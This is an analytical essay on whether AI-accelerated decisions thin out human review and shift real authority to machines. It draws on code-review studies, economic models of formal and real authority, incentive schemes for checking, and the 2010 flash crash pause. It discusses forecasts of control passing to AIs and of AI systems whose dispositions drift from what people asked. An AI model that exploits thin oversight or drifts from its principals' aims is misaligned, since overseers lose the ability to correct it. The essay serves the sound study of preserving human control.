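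There is still a good case for procedural tests. They can be applied to a single decision, whereas the counterfactual share, the responsibility measure and the results of planted errors all describe groups of decisions. An employer can also know in advance whether it complies. The conditions are not sufficient for control, but they are nearly necessary. A reviewer who has 20 seconds and no access to the file cannot reliably correct anything, and a regulator can establish that without estimating any entropies.

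Judging reviewers by procedure is also fairer to those who agree with the machine. When a machine is usually right, a conscientious officer will confirm nearly everything, so any measure that credits her only for changing outcomes will rate her the same as a colleague who approves proposals without reading them. Evidence of what she examined can distinguish the two. It also makes it harder for an organisation that gave her no time to check to blame her afterwards.

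A person affected by a decision has an interest in a hearing as well as in a correct result. Under the Colorado rules, as Staney reports them, a rejected candidate can ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days and without help from AI. The review is also a small experiment, because a reviewer decides the same case without the machine. An employer that counted how often the second decision differed from the first would learn something about whether the person or the machine had been deciding, though only from the candidates who asked for a review.

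## How AI speeds up decisions and what stays slow

When people say that AI makes decisions faster, they may mean that each decision takes less time (latency), that more decisions are made in a given period (throughput), or that someone revises a decision more often. One of these can speed up while another slows down. Whether a reviewer has time to disagree with a machine depends on which one the machine has sped up.

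Before the benefits office bought any software, it had a backlog of 600 claims. A new claimant waited five working days, and an officer spent 35 minutes of that time on her file. Hiring ten more officers would soon have eliminated the wait, although nobody would have read or thought any faster. Throughput can also rise while latency gets worse, if new work arrives faster than the office can clear it. Neither throughput nor latency measures how long anyone considered a particular case. The same limit applies to figures such as the tempo of strikes on Iran or the number of mammograms a radiologist reads in a week.

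The office might also review each recipient's entitlement more often. If it now does so once a year, software that gathers the documents could let it check every month and so correct wrong payments sooner. But more frequent decisions leave less time to see the effects of one before making the next. This matters little for benefit payments, but it is a real concern when setting interest rates, because their effects may take a year or more to appear.

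### The stages of a decision

A decision can be split into five stages: gathering facts, forming options, judging between them, committing to one and carrying it out. In the benefits office, an officer collects payslips and medical letters, works out which rules might apply, weighs the case and signs. The finance department then pays.

AI shortens the first two stages most. It can read a 60-page file and list the relevant rules in seconds. It can also recommend a decision and give reasons, but the officer then has to judge the recommendation. Committing to the decision may take a second if someone only has to press a button, or a month if a committee has to meet, and AI doesn't change this unless the organisation changes its procedure. Carrying out the decision gets faster when the action is digital, such as a payment or a change to a website, but construction work takes much the same time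 however quickly someone approved the plans.

AI also adds some work, because the user has to explain the problem and read the answer. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed people doing short tasks with the language model GPT-4o. The model took 2.89 seconds on average to respond. Users spent most of the remaining time writing prompts and dealing with the answers, so a faster model would have saved them almost no time.

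### Amdahl's law in the benefits office

When only part of a job gets faster, the rest limits the gain. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes. Even if *s* is infinite, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

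Suppose that preparation takes up 90% of an officer's 35 minutes, or 31.5 minutes, and judgement the other 3.5. Software then makes preparation ten times faster:

S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3

Preparation now takes 3.15 minutes and judgement still takes 3.5, so each claim takes 6.65 minutes. Judgement now takes up about 53% of the officer's time, up from 10%, because preparation is faster.

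The calculation is questionable because it treats preparation and judgement as separate. Three and a half minutes may have been enough to judge a case right after half an hour reading the file. An officer who has read only a summary may need longer, or may judge worse. Spending seven minutes checking the summary against the documents would halve the gain.

| Arrangement | Minutes per claim | Gain | Share of time spent judging | Claims a day, ten officers |
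|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 35 | none | 10% | 120 |
| Preparation ten times faster | 6.65 | 5.3 times | 53% | about 630 |
| The same, plus seven minutes of checking | 13.65 | 2.6 times | 26% | about 310 |
| Preparation takes no time | 3.5 | 10 times | 100% | 1,200 |

Faster preparation doesn't by itself shorten the review of each claim. With 150 claims arriving each day, an office that can decide 630 a day would clear its backlog in little more than a day. After that, three officers could handle the daily intake and still spend the full 3.5 minutes judging each claim.

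Suppose the office uses its new capacity to recheck all 120,000 recipients every month. With 20 working days in a month, that means 6,000 decisions a day. Ten officers have a total of 4,200 working minutes a day, which leaves 42 seconds for each decision. Judgement alone takes 210 seconds, so the office couldn't keep up even if preparation took no time.

The manager could tell officers to judge faster, which in practice means looking at less. She could have them review about 630 cases properly and let the other 90% or so go out as the software proposed, with no human in the loop. Or she could employ 95 officers instead of ten. Only the last option keeps 3.5 minutes of human judgement in every decision, and a manager who bought software to save money is unlikely to choose it. (Whether thin review also moves control to the software is a separate question.)

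### What happened to code review

Software development is a good place to look for this effect because programmers' tools record the time of almost every step. A programmer usually proposes a change as a "pull request", a set of edits that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main program. When a colleague must approve the request first, merging it is a small decision with a human in the loop.

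*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not cap spending on AI tools, so conditions were about as favourable as possible. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

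Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. Part of that rise was company-wide, and the main estimate of the gain from AI use is a more cautious 1.46 times. This isn't a firm causal figure either, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

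The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

There were 310 later pull requests for every 100 earlier ones. Given the shares above, about 39 of the earlier 100 got a written comment from a human reviewer and 11 got no human review. Of the later 310, about 65 got a comment and 99 got no human review. People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review rose ninefold.

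Latency did not improve in the same way. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled AI-authored reached review slightly sooner, but then took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection. They may have been harder changes in ways the comparison did not account for. Across the company, the time within which 90% of merged changes went through peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more changes skipped careful human review. For changes that still received a written human review, the figure peaked near 114 hours and remained around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

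It is unclear whether the skipped reviews would have been worth the time. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. If thin review had let through many more serious faults, we would expect more reversals. But a high merge rate can also reflect lenient review, and counts of reversals miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. Finding out what the missing reviewers would have caught would require planted errors or a later audit of the unreviewed code.

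The pattern is less uniform in publicly available code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a review from someone other than the author, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Among heavy users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work already received less review than other people's before AI agents could write it for them.

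### From code to finished products

After developers merge a code change, they still have to release it before users can benefit. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through successive generations of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

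The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted all the generations of tools wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, or recorded sets of changes. The rise in commits is the 180% increase in coding activity for which the paper is best known. But these developers worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that users can install.

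Demirer and colleagues explain this with "weak links", an economic idea close to Amdahl's law. Human effort and AI output are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two only work in fixed proportions and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. A simple production function with this elasticity is

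Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is what the AI-assisted stage produces, *H* is the human effort at the next stage, and *Y* is the result. (The exponent comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, and the equal weights are only for illustration.) If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling *X* raises *Y* to 1.21, and making *X* infinite raises it only to 1.26. The benefits office did better than this because its officers could move the time they saved into judging, whereas *H* stays fixed here.

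More new apps appeared after mid-2025 on four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. This makes it less likely that a 30% rise in releases understates the growth in software people are getting, even though a release can contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users take time to find and adopt new ones, in which case the slow step is outside the software industry.

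### Timing people with and without AI

Assigning AI at random avoids the problem of keen developers choosing it for themselves. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), people with access to Figma Make, which produces designs from written instructions, finished a set of tasks about 15 minutes (27%) sooner than people without it. One long task strongly influenced the 27% figure, and the saving is 20% if every task counts equally.

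Yu and colleagues found that AI saved no time on average on shorter tasks. They gave 836 people a mix of 24 tasks, from naming Olympic medallists to summarising an article, to do alone or with GPT-4o. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. It added about 111 seconds on a logic problem, apparently because the model's answers were long and hard to follow. Another 401 people, who only predicted how long such tasks would take, expected AI to save more than a minute per task.

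*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) seems to use the same 24 tasks, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it identified five that took longer with AI. Naming the colour that results from mixing white and black took about 35 seconds longer. A newer model than GPT-4o would hardly help with that question. People in Yu and colleagues' experiment reported less mental effort with AI, which may be one reason it seems faster than it is.

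AI can also improve an answer without saving time. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that readers answered questions better when documents had AI-generated links between passages and figures, but the time they took did not differ significantly. The paper suggests that readers may have found the relevant details sooner and then spent longer double-checking them, which is probably what one would want from a careful official.

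The best-known case of AI slowing people down comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* that 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in code they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The researchers also labelled activities in screen recordings, with separate labels for waiting for AI output, reading it and cleaning up the code. These results describe the tools of early 2025, and Dubach adds that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current gain.

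The mixed results fit a fairly consistent pattern, in which AI saves the most time when work is slow to produce but quick to check. A designer can see at once whether a page looks right, but a programmer who knows an old system thoroughly may need longer to check the AI's change than to write her own. Similarly, He and colleagues found a clear gain of about 44% in newer code, but only 12%, which could be chance, in code from before 2022. AI's work on many official decisions is also slow to check, because a plausible summary of a claim doesn't show which document it left out. This last point is an inference, since none of these experiments timed officials deciding cases.

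### AI as normal technology

If bottlenecks of this kind are everywhere, AI could improve very quickly while society changes slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They think that the large economic and social effects will take decades, that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing part of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI.

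In 2026 they described what stays slow more specifically. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* describes knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People decide what to build, then build it, then check it and answer for it. AI shortens the middle layer. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that each layer was about a third of the work and that the outer two had expanded to fill the time saved. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes in summarizing the argument that the outer layers also depend on a deep understanding of the code and the business. An engineer who no longer writes the code has to get that understanding some other way, just as the benefits officer does when she no longer reads the file.

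If the three layers are equal in size, Amdahl's law limits the gain from instant coding to 1/(1 − ⅓), or 1.5 times. The company that He and colleagues studied exceeded that on its own measure, the number of pull requests merged. But that number mostly reflects the output of the middle layer, and it was so high partly because the company put less human work into the last layer.

In the latest version of this view, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect less of existing institutions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation called STABL in November. They still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace more than AI capabilities do, but they also want the slow parts to get faster. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They think the next step is to find out whether testing could become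 quicker. The delay is therefore partly a matter of policy, and governments might decide to shorten it.

Even people who expect much more from AI agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow, though they disagree about how long it will stay slow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that there are "frictions to adopt things through enterprises", according to The New Indian Express' *AI speeds ahead, while governments and businesses struggle to catch up*.

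A common objection is that AI might start to improve itself. The journalist Derek Thompson, who praises the normal-technology essay, argues that once AI can write its own code, each system could help to build a better one, until AI advances much faster than human institutions can adapt. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that his framework would no longer hold if such a discontinuity occurred, though he is not very worried about it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure progress towards it, and report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Even a faster AI researcher would speed up a benefits office only if the office allowed it to.

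Mounk's objection in the interview is stronger because it does not depend on such a leap. He said that today's companies want a person to be accountable for each result, but a company built around AI from the start might be organised quite differently and replace some of that human judgement. Narayanan agreed that this is a key point of disagreement between him and critics who share his view of the timescale.

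The evidence from He and colleagues gives Mounk some support. Within ten months, an ordinary company with no plan to remove people routed a large part of its work around human reviewers. Some stages are slow because they depend on events that take time. For example, a drug whose side effects appear after a year needs at least a year's observation. Other stages are slow only because an organisation requires a person to look. The first kind will hold AI back however capable it becomes, but a manager can quickly abolish the second kind unless a law or a customer prevents it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions set the pace for now, but an institution can speed up by dropping human review, so people may not keep making the judgments.

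Slow adoption would not determine whether people or machines make the decisions, either. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objects to the word "normal" for this reason. The post interprets another interview as showing that Narayanan himself foresees AI systems that chief executives could defer to on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. Even if that change took thirty years, executives could end up using very little of their own judgment.

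### What has sped up so far

The best-supported speedup is in throughput, especially in producing things for people to decide about. The evidence comes mostly from software, where AI is furthest along, so other offices may well lag behind. Some self-contained tasks also take less time, but none of these studies shows people judging faster with the same care. The whole process did get faster at the company with the productivity target, but that was because more of the work bypassed the people who judge it.

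Some evidence suggests that decisions also get revised more often. In He and colleagues' study, developers using AI at April 2026 levels opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without it. The researchers couldn't tell how many of those bugs were old and how many came from the new code.

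## The argument that faster decisions move control to machines

The benefits office could speed up without giving its officers less time to judge each claim. Several writers nevertheless think that faster decisions will eventually move control to machines. None of them sets out the whole argument in numbered steps, but together they supply five premises:

1. Machine proposals become so good and so cheap that deciding without them is worse or slower.
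2. Those who decide sooner, or more often, gain on their rivals.
3. Human attention does not grow with the number of decisions, so people review each one less thoroughly.
4. Thin review erodes the knowledge and skill that people need in order to disagree.
5. Others adapt to the new tempo, so going back becomes costly.

The conclusion is that effective control moves to machines while people keep formal authority, without anyone choosing to give up control. Good proposals, competition and limited attention would make human review less thorough, and lost skill and the difficulty of going back would keep it that way. Someone who doubts the last two premises can accept the others and still expect people to take control back when they need it.

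### Where the argument comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" because they may act before we understand what they are doing. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later. But criticism that arrives after the machine has acted is useless, just as a driver may see a wall and still hit it before he can brake. Wiener therefore rejected the popular belief that a machine can only give out what people have put into it, and so must always remain open to human interference.

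Wiener thought that people need to know when to stop a machine, as well as having the power to do so. He compared people who lack that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his limbs. In another of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Bottle-making isn't especially fast, so the problem must be that information reaches the owner even more slowly.

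In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial control rooms where a computer runs the plant and an operator takes over if something goes wrong. Operators lose manual skills they don't use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. Yet an emergency calls for more skill than usual. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

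Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor such a system. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company has installed a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account, the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

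In a 2018 podcast interview, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a case in which extra time might not help people decide. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that no person can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they reject every such design, they give up much of what the AI could do for them.

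Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, combine most of these ideas in a short passage of a paper that is mainly about deterrence between states. They predict that firms which refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind, and that once AI-managed operations set the pace, keeping up will require still more AI. People then lose the skills to take command again, and switching the systems off becomes as costly as switching off the power grid. Armies have to follow, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it. Many small decisions, each of which saves time or money, end up leaving "effective control in the hands of AIs." The passage is a forecast and offers no measurements of any of these steps. (Kulveit and colleagues make a related case about whole societies, under the name gradual disempowerment.)

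### Why a manager may sensibly check less

A competent manager may let review decline even when it matters, for a reason economists described before anyone applied it to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority from real authority, or effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal has the right to choose between several projects, and an agent who works for her can investigate them. Nobody knows at the start how the projects would turn out.

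The principal learns the facts with probability *E*, and the agent learns them with probability *e*. If she knows them, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent knows them, he recommends the one he likes best, and she approves it because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. If neither knows them, nothing happens. The agent's real authority is measured by the probability that only he knows the facts and so gets his way, which is (1 − *E*)*e*.

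Let *B* be what the principal gains from her favourite project. The agent's favourite gives her α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Checking costs her *g*(*E*), so her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

Checking a little more replaces some cases worth *e*α*B* with cases worth *B*, so the marginal value of her own checking is (1 − α*e*)*B*. She should stop when the effort of further checking outweighs that value.

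Suppose the agent is a machine and α is 0.9. If the machine learns the facts half the time, the marginal value of checking is (1 − 0.45)*B* = 0.55*B*. If it improves and learns them 99% of the time, the value falls to (1 − 0.891)*B*, or about 0.11*B*. Checking is then worth only a fifth as much, even though the manager is no lazier or busier than before.

The table adds an invented cost of checking, *g*(*E*) = ½*BE*², and treats α as the probability that the manager and the machine prefer the same project.

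| | Machine knows the facts 50% of the time | Machine knows the facts 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value of checking | 0.55*B* | 0.11*B* |
| Manager learns the facts | 55% | 11% |
| Machine's choice goes through, (1 − *E*)*e* | 22.5% | 88% |
| Nobody knows enough to act | 22.5% | 1% |
| A project the manager would not have chosen goes ahead | 2% | 9% |
| Manager gets her favourite project | 75% | 90% |

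The machine's real authority almost quadruples, but the manager gets her favourite project more often than before. Her control has therefore increased by the goal-based definition of effective control. Aghion and Tirole use the term more narrowly, so that effective control belongs to whoever's knowledge determines the choice. The five-premise argument is much more convincing about control in their sense than about control over outcomes.

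The model also covers a manager with too many subordinates. If *m* of them each make a proposal and her cost depends on the total amount of checking, she does the same total amount for any *m* under the cost curve above. With ten proposals instead of one, her chance of knowing the facts about any particular proposal falls from 11% to about 1%, and the machine's choice goes through 98% of the time.

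Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who see the annual report only when it is finished and usually have to approve it. They model this by letting the principal start checking after the proposal arrives, but she loses an hour of the project's return for every hour she delays. Suppose she has a constant chance of finding out the truth, takes one hour on average to do so, and ignores interest. She should then approve at once if the opportunity will last less than α/(1 − α) hours. If α is 0.9, that is nine hours, and if the opportunity lasts 24 hours, she should check for up to 15 before giving up and approving it. If α is 0.99, she should immediately approve anything that will last less than 99 hours. So even a manager with several days available may do best to approve immediately if she trusts the machine enough.

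### Where an AI system fits the model badly

Much of the paper is about motivating the human agent. He investigates less if he expects the principal to overrule him, so she may gain by leaving him alone. The paper therefore concludes that firms should give managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere. An AI system doesn't work less hard on the next file because someone rejected its last proposal. A company that overloads the people reviewing its AI therefore loses control without getting extra effort in return.

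In the model, an agent who knows nothing also admits it and recommends doing nothing. A language model that lacks the facts may instead produce a fluent proposal. The manager would then approve a guess in the 1% of cases where, in the original model, nobody acts.

Approval also cannot do serious harm in the basic model, because any project the agent recommends has some value to the principal. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that an agent might sometimes impose very bad decisions, which would be a reason not to give him formal authority. Suppose that whenever the machine and the manager prefer different projects, she loses 5*B* from the machine's choice. The marginal value of checking is then (1 − α*e*)*B* + 5*e*(1 − α)*B*. As the machine improves from 50% to 99%, this value falls only from 0.80*B* to about 0.60*B*. The argument for checking less is therefore strong for choosing office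 furniture and much weaker for weapons or drug doses.

In the model, the manager learns the facts for herself. If she instead learns them from a summary by the system that made the proposal, she may feel well informed while *E* is close to zero. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI decision support, points out that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers still have to sign off. A manager could study every option carefully and never find out which ones the system had left out.

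Last, everyone in the model knows α, and it doesn't change. A human agent's interests differ from the principal's because he wants an easier job or a better career. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that for AI, misalignment and behavioural drift should replace these motives, meaning that the system's dispositions differ, or come to differ, from what the person asked for. The company that sells the system may also have ordinary interests. A manager can ask an experienced colleague how an employee's career plans affect his advice, but she has much less information about how an AI system's advice might change when its supplier updates the software overnight.

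### Whether proposals become good enough

Some tasks in the timing experiments took longer with AI, which counts against the claim that people always do worse without it. Even accurate AI can make the combined result worse if it leads people to try less hard.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models this second possibility. In one version of the model, a worker makes an effort only if the AI's reliability *q* is below (β − γ)/β, where β is in effect what her effort adds when the AI's help fails, and γ is how much the effort reduces her payoff. If β is 10 and γ is 1, she makes a full effort when the AI is 89% reliable and none when it is 91% reliable, so the small improvement can lower total output. She stops all at once, whereas Aghion and Tirole's manager checks gradually less.

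An organisation may never find out that a tool is making its results worse, and so may keep using it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may fail to learn whether it is better than they are, because they explore too little and their choice of what to verify biases the evidence they see. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that people believe deciding without the machine is worse.

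Some decisions, such as how generous benefits should be, have no agreed standard. A machine can estimate the cost of each option, but a proposal about what Parliament should value doesn't become "better" in the way a credit score becomes more accurate. The premise applies most clearly to choices about how to reach a goal.

### Races and errors

Many decisions face no competitive pressure to be fast. The benefits office has no competitor, because a claimant can't take her claim to another state that decides sooner. Even in business, speed may cost more than it earns. Suppose a lender that answers within an hour wins five extra loans per hundred applicants, each worth £1,000 to it, but its shorter review lets through one extra bad loan that costs £10,000. The lender loses £5,000 per hundred applicants by being faster, so a slower rival doesn't need to speed up.

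This reply works only if the losses arrive in time and fall on whoever made the decision. If borrowers take three years to default, the fast lender may grow, attract investors and push its rivals to copy it in the meantime. If the loss falls on someone else, such as a rejected applicant who would have repaid, competition may never correct the mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they predict that anyone who declines to rely on AI will fall behind, though their prediction is more plausible in markets where the gains come before the losses.

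Removing competition wouldn't remove the pressure either. Christiano thought competition was the main reason AI is dangerous, but he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it. His reason was that most people want better things soon and would use AI as soon as it was practical. A benefits minister might speed up the office simply because claimants are waiting for their money.

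### When people can't read everything

There is no reliable figure for how many machine decisions one person can oversee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "span of control", the number of subordinates a manager can supervise, and says organisations need to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Whatever the number is, a company can usually copy software more cheaply than it can train another expert.

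People may also have little reason to use the attention they have. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer if its chance of being right exceeds her own minus an allowance for effort. For example, an officer would be right 95% of the time on her own, and the software is right 92% of the time. If the effort of working out the answer offsets 5% of what being right is worth to her, the allowance lowers her 95% to 90%, so she accepts the software's less accurate answer.

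Paying workers for accuracy becomes an expensive way to keep them checking the AI's answers as the AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study workers whose effort the employer can't see. If a worker earns a fixed reward for each correct answer, checking helps her only when the AI has made a mistake, which happens with probability *p*. They prove that to keep her effort above any given level, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the minimum payment rises tenfold, and most of the money pays for answers the AI got right by itself.

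More elaborate payments for accuracy don't remove the problem, but they might make it milder. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Yin and colleagues show only that the cost must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. This lower bound less than doubles when the error rate *p* falls from 5% to 0.5%. Their model also assumes that the worker cares only about money and effort, but a real official may check a file because a family's rent depends on it.

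Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a fraction ρ of the tasks and paying a bonus *b* for each one the worker corrects. In their simplest example, a worker who doesn't mind risk catches a share ρ*b* of errors, however accurate the AI is. If one task in twenty has a planted error, the employer needs a bonus of 8 to get a 40% catch rate, in units where full effort on one task costs ½. The worker earns the bonus only occasionally, so the average cost is 0.16 per task. Getting the same catch rate by paying for every correct answer would cost about 7.8 per task if the AI's error rate is 5%, and about 80 if it is 0.5%.

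Bainbridge advised against this because she thought operators would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate was artificially raised. She cited a study in which computer assistance made results worse, since the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The disagreement matters less if the employer plants only a few cases and removes them before they take effect, which is easier with benefit claims than in the control room of a running plant.

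An organisation can also check a sample of its decisions. To estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, an office has to recheck about 1,800 randomly chosen decisions, whether it makes a hundred thousand a month or ten million. At 35 minutes each, that would take ten officers 15 working days. So people can know how well a policy is working without spending more time on checks as the number of decisions grows. Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, however. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,800 has less than a 2% chance of including one.

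*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm that allocates a fixed number of human checks as it learns which tasks need them most. This should catch more errors per hour than random checks alone, but the office should keep some random checks in case the algorithm assigns too few to tasks that need them.

AI could also help the reviewer. Christiano proposed having a person oversee an AI system with the help of several copies of its current version, so that the overseer grows more capable along with the system. He expected the person's role to become quite small by the end. If the copies share the system's blind spots, they will miss the same errors.

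*Behavioural feasible set* points to an older idea from economics that may help: having advocates argue against one another so that each exposes what the other left out. When one system proposes rejecting a claim, a second could argue for approving it. But extra information is not enough by itself. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The paper holds that reviewers need to see objections and be able to ask for more checks, in addition to having the access to evidence and the power to override that the legal tests look for.

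### The five-second pause of 2010

People can set limits in advance for decisions that are too fast to review. Bainbridge recommended this for failures that unfold within seconds, calling for a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. She thought nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and failure would be unacceptable.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 in the American stock market provided a test. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an automated program was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts for a firm that wanted to hedge its investments. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion. Long-term sellers combined had sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000.

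At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini. The exchange had built this safeguard to stop a cascade of automatic sell orders, in which each sale lowers the price and sets off the next. According to IFM, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nobody could complete a trade. Trading resumed five seconds later, prices stabilised, and the E-Mini began to recover.

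CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting traders place the buy orders that turned the market. It had an interest in saying so, but slides from the SEC, one of the two regulators that investigated, also show the rebound starting with the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, although nobody can know what would have happened without it.

A machine halted the market by applying a rule that people had chosen earlier, and it did so faster than they could have. No person studied the market and made that decision during those five seconds. People still kept some control over the outcome, though not over the individual trades. This is a good reply to the claim that high speed must put events beyond human control. It also fits Wiener's warning, since the exchange had decided in advance when to stop the machine.

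The pause did not solve everything. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second shortage of buyers began at 2:45 and that the selling program carried on until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. The futures industry association FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee later said the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. The exchange also had an unusually easy signal to watch, because a falling price is visible within milliseconds. A benefits office has no comparable number to show when its software starts to misapply the law.

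### Keeping the ability to disagree

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by running the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or by practising on simulators if that was impractical. Operators can learn how a plant behaves from a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, they also need to practise general ways of solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

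*The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a formula that makes this more precise. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ how fast people gain skill from dealing with its failures, and γ how fast unused skill decays. The share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is

*h* = γ/(φπ + γ)

If φ is 20 times γ and the AI fails in 5% of cases, people must work on half the cases themselves. If the failure rate falls to 0.5%, they must work on 91%. The paper estimates that radiologists would need to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive machine input to preserve their unaided skill, but few radiology departments would buy AI with that restriction.

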